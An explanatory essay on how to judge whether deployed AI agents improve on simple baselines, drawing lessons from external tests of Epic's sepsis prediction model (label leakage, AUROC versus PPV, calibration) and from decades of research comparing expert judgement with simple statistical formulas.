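# Do Deployed AI Agents Beat Simple Baselines? Lessons from Failed Clinical Prediction Tools

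## What it means for an agent to beat a baseline

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps to complete a task, usually with tools such as a search engine or an order database. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and prepare insurance paperwork, and they often publish a success rate. Suppose a company says that its agent resolves 70% of support requests, or 700 out of every 1,000. If the scripted chatbot it replaced would have resolved 650, the agent has added 50. If the chatbot would have resolved 400, the agent has added 300, and if it would have resolved 720, the agent resolves 20 fewer. If staff already resolved nearly all the requests that the chatbot could not, any gain from the agent is in time or money, not in resolved requests.

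Published claims often leave out the numbers needed to compare an agent with a baseline. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, a case study of the support agent Fin, gives an average resolution rate of 51% alongside the 86% in its title. It reports that response time fell from 30 minutes to seconds, but gives no earlier resolution rate. Salesforce's *Discover OpenTable's secret sauce to building AI agents* (2025) compares the restaurant-booking company's agent with its earlier, scripted chatbot and reports a 40% better resolution rate. It doesn't give the absolute rates, so a relative gain of 40% could mean a rise from 50% to 70%, or from 10% to 14%.

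The resolution rate can also change without any change in the agent. In mid-2026, Fin's resolution rate stopped including conversations in which the agent was active but had no chance to answer. In the vendor's example, a business has 1,000 conversations in a month. The agent is active in 750, gets to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The new definition raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500), but the agent still resolves 25% of all conversations, a figure the vendor reports separately.

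Misjudging what an agent has changed can lead to bad decisions. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports that Commonwealth Bank announced 45 customer service job cuts, saying a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Within weeks the bank reversed the cuts and, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, confirmed that the decision had been wrong. Call volumes rise and fall for many reasons, so a drop after a launch is weak evidence that the bot caused it until someone estimates what the volume would have been without the bot.

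### Agents, scaffolds, baselines and sites

No sharp line separates agents from ordinary software. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider a system more of an agent if it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or lets the language model, rather than a fixed program, control what happens next. This last property separates an agent from a scripted workflow, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps and the program calls the model at set points (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The guide advises developers to start with a workflow and move to an agent only when the task needs one, which makes the workflow an obvious baseline. Much of what companies call an agent is close to a workflow, including 16 of the 20 deployed systems that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined through interviews in *Measuring Agents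 in Production*.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) draws on a public leaderboard of tasks in a computer terminal, where 101 agents used a total of 23 scaffolds, including OpenHands, Codex CLI and Aider. If a new agent has both a new scaffold and a newer model than its rival, a higher score does not show which of the two helped.

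A baseline is the simpler or existing way of doing a task that a new tool is compared with to measure its gain. One kind of baseline is usual practice, which is what people and existing software do without the new tool. A site is a place where the tool is used, such as a hospital, company or codebase, with its own people, data and routines.

The test site matters because a system can do well where its developers built it and badly elsewhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as evaluating a model on different but relevant data that played no part in its development. The evaluator applies the model as originally specified, without refitting it. Data from a later year at the same hospital can meet this definition. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls that temporal validation, and calls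 a test at another location geographic validation. A claim that a tool will work elsewhere needs the stricter kind of test, in which the finished system is run on data or tasks from a site that had no part in development. Even then, a tool that does well at one new hospital may do badly at another.

### Three different comparisons

People who say that an agent is "better" may be comparing it with a simpler agent, a formula or usual practice. An agent can beat one of these baselines and lose to another.

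Comparing an agent with a simpler one tests whether the added complexity is worthwhile. Language models give varying answers to the same question, so calling one several times can raise accuracy without an elaborate design. Kapoor and colleagues built three simple agents, some of which did little more than make repeated calls, and ran them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The simple agents did better than many of the leading complex ones and cost much less. The models used are now old, but the reasoning does not depend on them. A developer whose agent beats a simpler one knows that the design works, but not whether the task needed an agent.

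A formula can serve as a baseline when the task ends in a prediction or a choice, such as which borrower will default or which patient to see first. Combining information by a fixed rule is called mechanical prediction, and weighing it case by case is called holistic judgement. An agent that reads a whole file and then gives a verdict is closer to holistic judgement. The baseline might be a weighted sum of five numbers from the same file, and if the sum predicts just as well, the agent has added cost and delay but no accuracy. A formula can't serve as a baseline for an agent that repairs software or rebooks a flight, because it can't do those tasks.

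Comparing an agent with usual practice tests whether the organisation is better off with the agent. Usual practice is usually a mixture of software and human work. On Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, a rule-based chatbot sorted inquiries and passed those it could not resolve to remote workers, who followed the company's decision trees. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 in which the company randomly assigned 647 of these workers either to carry on as before or to supervise a new agent alongside their ordinary chats.

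Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent. It took on 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without a worker stepping in. At those rates, an agent would complete about 2% of all chats by itself. Across the eligible chats, average duration fell by 16.8%, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

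The experiment also shows why counting the agent's own successes is a poor substitute for this comparison. Chats that the agent finished alone took 64.6% less time than similar chats with a human worker. But when the monitoring software handed a chat over because the problem was beyond the agent, that chat took 19.1% longer than a similar one that a worker had handled from the start. A count of successes would leave out this delay. It would also leave out the slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points) that workers with an agent earned on chats the agent never touched, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the attention the agent had freed. The 35% figure is weak evidence about current agents, which run on much stronger models, but anyone could repeat the experiment with a current agent.

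### Why clinical risk models are a useful precedent

Hospitals met the same problem earlier with risk models, which use a patient's records to estimate how likely an event is, such as death, readmission or sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, trained several proprietary risk models on data from a small number of hospitals. Hospitals adopted them widely, and Epic reported their accuracy in its own documentation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 later outside tests, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Three models, including the Epic Sepsis Model, scored below the range Epic had reported. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the end-of-life index, for example, scored 0.76, while Epic had reported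 0.89. Epic's index of patient deterioration scored 0.79, close to the reported 0.80. Epic's numbers were sometimes right, but a hospital could not have known which ones to trust without an outside test.

The analogy with clinical prediction tools is weaker in two ways. First, a risk model outputs a score and a nurse or doctor decides what to do about it, whereas an agent issues the refund or edits the code itself. Its mistakes can do harm before anyone looks at them, and a test has to judge the result of a whole chain of steps. Second, agents change version more often. Four years passed between the first and second versions of Epic's sepsis model, while an agent's developer can swap in a new language model whenever one comes out. The swap is not always an improvement. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept old models running because newer ones broke its agent. A test of an agent may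 therefore describe a version that nobody uses any more, while an outside test of a hospital model can stay relevant for years.

### The measures, with 1,000 admissions

Much of the clinical evidence uses a few standard measures, which apply equally to an agent that flags suspicious payments or faulty code. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that an alert flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose 40 of 1,000 hospital admissions involve sepsis. An alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% would catch 24 of the 40 and wrongly flag 17% of the other 960, or about 163 people.

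| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alert | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 24 out of 187, or about 13%. Staff would have to check roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition:

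PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.163), or 0.128. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sensitivity, specificity and PPV as in this example for the second version of Epic's model at the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the analysed admissions involved sepsis.

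Whether a PPV of 13% is good depends on the baseline. Checking patients at random would find sepsis 4% of the time, so the alert roughly triples the yield of each check. But the alert classifies 821 of 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never raises an alert classifies 960 correctly. That rule would miss every case of sepsis, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector of rare events. Even with a low PPV, the extra checks may be worthwhile when each one is brief and the event is often fatal, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out.

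PPV depends heavily on prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 47% in a ward where one patient in five has sepsis and about 3% where one in a hundred does. An alert can therefore become much less useful at a new site even if it separates sick patients from healthy ones as well as before.

The most common headline measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on how common the condition is. It is the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case. In the example, pairing each of the 40 patients with sepsis with each of the 960 without gives 38,400 pairs. At the AUROC of 0.82 that the model achieved at Michigan, it ranks about 31,500 of them correctly. If the number of patients without sepsis doubled and the spread of scores stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.82, but false alarms would double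 to about 326 and PPV would fall to 7%.

A tool can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of alerts were correct because just 1.8% of admissions involved sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC (0.85), but 26% of alerts were correct, with sepsis in 6.4% of admissions. AUROC also averages over every possible alert threshold, including those that no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sample scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, but at a workable threshold only 11% of its alerts are correct. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and 30% of its alerts are correct, though it catches 70% of events while the first catches 85%.

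Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. AUROC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk, for example, leaves it unchanged. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. On data from outside its development set, the model had an AUROC of 0.81. Its predictions were accurate for risks up to about 15% but too high above 20%. A doctor who reserved a treatment for patients above some level of risk in that range would have given it to some patients whose actual risk was lower.

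An alert threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another for similar reasons. Epic's sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100. The cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though Epic's customers had already tuned the model to each site. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have missed more of its sepsis cases.

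## The sepsis alert that failed outside tests

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic offered hospitals a model meant to find patients staff might overlook. Hospitals began installing it in 2017, and the Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. By 2021, the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

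### How Epic built the model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data. Epic developed the model using records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The inputs covered demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics. The software recalculated its 0-to-100 score several times an hour, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

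To train such a model, a developer has to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who later helped to test the model, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Hospitals buy an early warning tool to find cases before clinicians recognise them.

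Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an early test from Colorado outside the company's own documents, covered 8,206 stays at five hospitals in 2017. The preprint was not independent, because one of its authors worked for Epic, but it compared the model with a baseline, the Early Warning Score from 0 to 21 that the hospitals' sepsis detection programme already used. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.73, below the company's range but well above the older score's 0.62. With both thresholds set at 5, Epic's model caught 66% of cases and 44% of its alerts were correct, compared with 61% and 33% for the older score.

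The high share of sepsis cases and the late alerts make this result less encouraging. Bennett and colleagues identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and found it in 18% of the stays. At a hospital where the share was 7%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of only about 20%. Among the patients it flagged, Epic's model typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff first drew blood to measure lactate, a test doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues note that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

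### The Michigan test

Singh chaired a University of Michigan committee overseeing the health system's use of machine learning. The university had a licence for Epic's model, but Singh found no independent evidence that it worked. He and his colleagues tested it on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it combined a billing code for sepsis with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By that definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

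The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. At Michigan's threshold of 6, it raised an alert for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

Singh's team also compared the alerts with what clinicians were already doing. They counted treatment as timely if the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 did not get timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% got them anyway. These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how the model and the clinicians overlapped:

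| Patients with sepsis | Model raised an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely antibiotics | 660 | about 1,025 | about 1,685 |
| No timely antibiotics | 183 | about 685 | about 870 |
| Total | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis in time, while the model flagged one-third. The alert could still have helped by finding the patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, but it flagged only about a fifth of them (183 of 870). The 7% given in some news reports is those 183 as a share of all patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 38 patients in total for each of the 183. These figures are only rough measures of what the alert could add, because a doctor may give antibiotics for another infection without suspecting sepsis, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

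The workload depends on how staff respond to repeated alerts. If they check each patient only at the first alert, they examine about eight patients to find one who has sepsis or will develop it during the stay. If they check at every alert, they need 109 evaluations to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next four hours, as Healthcare Innovation reports. In April 2020, soon after the first patients with COVID-19 arrived, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The pandemic had changed who was in hospital, so the pause is weak evidence of how many alerts staff get in an ordinary month.

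### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. It said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that a hospital should do before switching the model on (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). In Epic's view, the threshold was so low that it suited only a rapid response team, which wants to catch more possible cases, and doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one.

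This defence is weak. A Michigan committee had chosen the threshold for the hospital's own alerts, so it was not hypothetical, and it lay within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have caught even fewer than the 33% of cases it did catch. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Other kinds of tuning might have helped, but version 1 had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, trains on each hospital's own data.

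Epic also argued that clinicians recognise many septic patients without help and that the model is meant to find the rest. By that standard, the 183 patients were a success. Epic was right that the cases a model adds matter more than the total it detects, but the 183 must be weighed against the 6,971 stays the model flagged. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes a further claim, that the model had identified patients "up to 4 hours earlier" than clinicians. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show how early a typical alert came.

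Epic responded to criticism about secrecy by saying that its customers' administrators could see the model's full formula, inputs and accuracy figures. This let hospitals examine the model after buying it, but did not give outside researchers the same access. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, though this association does not show that the alert caused the reduction.

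Epic's best point was about the definition of sepsis, and Singh largely conceded it. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began. AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.83 can both be correct if they are based on different definitions. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that a definition based on codes alone is not the one that matters to patients. The Colorado result is consistent with the definition affecting the AUROC, since Bennett and colleagues used billing codes and got 0.73, between the other two figures. But the hospitals also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the definitions and how much to the hospitals.

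The same problem affected Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts that IBM publicised up to 96% agreement with a panel of specialists for lung cancer. Researchers in Korea later found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer, or 65.8% when they also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration". The 96% is not directly comparable with either Korean figure because the cancers differ. But the Korean figures describe the same patients, so the 17-point difference between them comes from the looser definition of agreement.

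The sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel and colleagues pooled 11 sets of results, covering more than 900,000 patients, and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. When their review appeared in 2026, Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that the company itself advised local testing, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Version 2 has scored higher in outside tests, though its results also vary between hospitals.

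A logistic regression is among the easiest predictive models to test because it always gives the same score for the same inputs. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that health systems should pay for data scientists who can run such tests. Fierce Healthcare quotes their warning that hospitals may be unable to test more complex tools themselves. The developer would then have to publish the model's inputs, its performance and the settings in which that performance was measured, or provide code and data on request.

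### Predictions that came after the doctors

Singh's team had counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often start treatment earlier, when they only suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor is worried about a patient at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:20 the model takes in the order and its score rises above the threshold. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria. If every score before 11:00 counts, the model gets credit for a warning 40 minutes in advance, although the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

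This is an example of label leakage, in which a model's inputs already reveal the outcome, or someone's recognition of it, and so inflate its test score. Leakage can occur even when the input is accurate and available at the time the model runs. Patients with an order for antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but the person who placed the order learns nothing from an alert based on it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this period. It used 77,582 stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, it identified the first sign that clinicians had begun to respond, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 84.8% of cases, at least one of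 these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Clinicians typically ordered antibiotics 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues then scored the same model three times, using less of the record each time. A stay's score was the highest value the model gave before the cutoff, because a hospital's alert goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold. They also trained a simple logistic regression as a baseline, using vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but nothing that clinicians had ordered during the stay.

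| Predictions counted | Epic model: AUROC | Epic model: sensitivity | Epic model: PPV | Simple regression: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | not reported |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Epic's model looked excellent when predictions from the whole stay were counted, but many of those came after the patient already had sepsis. Counting only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis lowered the AUROC to 0.62, almost the same as in the 2021 study. Counting only those made before the clinicians' first order lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The PPV was 5%, and about 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so staff who checked patients at random would have found about as many cases per check.

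Before the sepsis criteria were met, the simple regression scored 0.60 and the Epic model scored 0.62, so a proprietary model used in hundreds of hospitals was barely more accurate than a basic one that ignored everything doctors had ordered. Before the first order, the regression scored 0.51 and the Epic model 0.47. That difference is statistically clear but has no practical value, because no hospital should use either model for early warning. It would be true but misleading for a developer to report only that the regression "outperformed" Epic's model at this stage.

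Leakage does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. At the time of the first test or treatment order, the typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by how much data the model had. In every group, the model did worse before the clinicians' first order than before the criteria were met, though the gap narrowed as the amount of data increased. The simple regression could not use orders as clues, yet its AUROC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied partly on what clinicians had done, but much of the decline would have happened anyway.

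The scoring method may also have contributed. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. If scoring stops after a few hours for a patient with sepsis but continues until discharge for a patient without it, the patient without sepsis has many more chances to reach a high score. This would lower any model's AUROC and could help explain how one model's fell below 0.5. It is less of a problem for the comparison between the two models because it would affect both.

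The last row of the table may understate how useful the alert is. In 47% of stays with sepsis, the first order was for a lactate measurement. A doctor who orders one may only faintly suspect sepsis, so an alert that arrived after the blood test but before any antibiotics could still speed up treatment. When Kamran and colleagues ignored diagnostic tests and used only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. That is better than 0.47, but still far too low for a useful early warning.

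*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with timing in a later test, which covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas in 2023. Among patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The alert caught 14.7% of the cases that arose within its six-hour window, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. An alert that went off at random caught only 1.3% of cases, so Epic's model easily beat that baseline, but no hospital would use a random alert. Ostermayer and colleagues write that a model has to be tested against clinicians working without it before anyone can say that it adds value. Their data could not provide that test because the alert was switched on throughout the year. The alert may also have prompted some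 of the antibiotics and blood cultures that formed part of their definition of sepsis.

### Five faults, and how they appear in agents

Fixing one of the faults in this case would not have fixed the others. Bennett and colleagues had a baseline and tested the model at hospitals that used it, but they kept the billing codes and counted late alerts as successes. Testing at a new site would not have been enough either. Michigan had no part in developing the model, yet the AUROC there was 0.87 when the test included every prediction, higher than any Epic had claimed. A hospital that ran only that test would have concluded that Epic had understated the model's performance.

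Each fault has a close counterpart in claims about agents:

| Fault in the sepsis case | Agent counterpart |
|---|---|
| No baseline: an AUROC alone gave no comparison with clinicians or a simple formula. | A company reports its agent's success rate but not that of a simpler agent or its staff on the same tasks. |
| A convenient outcome: billing codes stood in for sepsis. | A support request counts as resolved because the customer stopped replying. |
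| Label leakage: the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. | A coding agent gets an old bug report with the eventual fix in the comments. |
| No outside test: hospitals installed the model before anyone had published an independent one. | A developer tests an agent only on the codebase where it built the agent. |
| No measured effect on care: accuracy figures did not show whether patients got treatment sooner. | An agent drafts thousands of replies, and nobody checks whether customers get help sooner. |

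## Why simple formulas are hard to beat

Most of the evidence suggests that formulas are hard to beat, even though the Epic Sepsis Model, itself a formula, did poorly compared with doctors. Researchers have compared expert judgement with statistical methods since the parole studies of the 1920s, and the statistical methods have usually done better (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Many of the winning formulas just add up a few numbers. Anyone claiming that an agent predicts well therefore has to show that it predicts better than such a formula.

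### Seventy years of comparisons

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Psychologists of the time often had to predict who would recover, reoffend or drop out of college. Meehl called holistic judgement "clinical" prediction and mechanical prediction "statistical" or "actuarial". In a passage that Sines (1970) quotes, he wrote only that there was no convincing reason to think rules and clinicians equally suited to every task, and that existing practice deserved a more critical look, not that rules always win.

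Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons, and in every one the formula predicted at least as well as human judgment. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes how Theodore Sarbin tested college counsellors against an equation with two inputs, a student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors knew both numbers and had also interviewed the students, yet their predictions of college grades were no better than the equation's.

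Later reviews reached the same conclusion with more studies. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons. They said a fair comparison should give the expert and the formula the same information and test the formula on cases that its developer did not use to build it. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies. Only eight clearly favoured the expert, and the rest split almost evenly between clear wins for the formula and ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, judges that his 1954 conclusion has held up.

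A 2006 meta-analysis covered only mental health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the formulas were 13% more accurate. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available to each side.

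These gains are modest, and nearly half of Grove's studies were ties. But even in a tie, the formula is the better choice if the alternative costs more.

Diagnosis is a partial exception to the pattern. A systematic review of diagnostic rules found that they were rarely better than doctors' own judgement. The rules and the doctors differed mostly in their threshold for diagnosis, and whichever ruled out the condition in more patients also tended to miss more cases.

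### A formula that copies the expert

Building a formula normally takes data on outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a way to build one without such data. A researcher collects an expert's judgements on a few hundred cases, fits a regression that predicts those judgements from the facts the expert saw, and then uses the regression in place of the expert. The regression reflects only how this expert tends to weigh the evidence.

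Such a copy can be more accurate than the original expert because experts are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same file differently on Tuesday and on Friday, and these random changes can only make the ratings less accurate. The regression keeps the expert's usual weights and drops the random changes. It also drops any insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a pattern that matters only when two symptoms occur together. The copy beats the expert if the random changes hurt the expert's accuracy more than the insight helps it.

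An equation from research on judgement, known as the lens model equation, makes the trade-off exact:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All five quantities are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

- r is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the actual outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the inputs. It measures how predictable the world is by a linear formula.
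- Rs is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It falls when the expert is inconsistent, and also when the expert uses patterns that a sum can't express.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, the one for the world and the one for the expert. It is high when the expert weighs the evidence roughly as it should be weighed.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert departs from the usual weights in cases where the outcome departs from the linear formula too, and in the same direction.

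An expert might weigh the evidence well (G = 0.9) in a fairly predictable world (Re = 0.7), but be only moderately consistent (Rs = 0.7) and have no insight beyond the weighted sum (C = 0). The expert's accuracy would then be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. A formula that copies the expert's weights applies them with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1 and the accuracy rises to G × Re, or 0.63. That is close to the 0.70 of the best possible linear formula, which can't be built without outcome data.

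The expert can match the formula only through C. With these numbers, the product of the two square roots is 0.51, so the expert's accuracy is 0.44 + 0.51C, which reaches 0.63 when C is about 0.37. The expert's departures from routine would have to be right often enough to produce a correlation that large.

Goldberg measured these quantities for 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on how likely they were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered and that simply adding them up would work badly, so the task should have suited experts.

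For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The psychologists had some insight beyond the weighted sum, but they would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match their copies. Their average accuracy was 0.28, against 0.31 for the copies, and 25 of the 29 copies beat the psychologist they imitated. Goldberg also built each copy from about a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, and the copy beat the psychologist 72% of the time.

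The gain of 0.03 is small, and the average psychologist did better than the copy at two of the seven hospitals and clinics that Goldberg's patients came from. At one of these two, with 181 patients, the psychologists scored 0.20 and the copies 0.13. An organisation that had tested only there would have concluded that experts beat their copies.

### Why equal weights lose so little

If a copied formula works because it is consistent, perhaps the expert's weights hardly matter. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested this with two cruder formulas in work published in 1974, which Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarised in 1979. One used random weights, with only the direction of each input fixed in advance, so that a higher aptitude score always counted in a student's favour. The other gave every input the same weight. The table shows how well each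 method's predictions correlated with the outcomes:

| What was predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
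| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

Random weights roughly matched or beat the copies in four of the five rows, and equal weights beat both the judges and their copies in all five. So the copies' success did not depend on the judges' particular weights. The judges contributed mainly by knowing which inputs mattered and in which direction.

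The exact weights matter little, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, measured on the same scale, have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 with an outcome. The best formula gives the stronger input twice the weight and achieves a correlation of √(0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.45. Equal weights achieve (0.4 + 0.2) ÷ √2, or 0.42. Getting the direction of the weaker input wrong does much more damage, cutting the equal-weight correlation to 0.14.

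Different weighted sums of the same inputs also tend to rank cases in much the same order. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93. The inputs need a common scale first, because adding an exam score between 500 and 800 to a grade average between 3 and 4 would in effect ignore the grades.

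Equal weights can even beat a regression, because a regression has to estimate its weights from a limited number of cases and partly fits chance patterns in them. According to Dawes, equal weights tend to predict new cases better when there are fewer than 15 to 20 cases per input. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 inputs, or about 78 patients per input, and there the regression predicted much better than equal weights (0.46 against 0.34).

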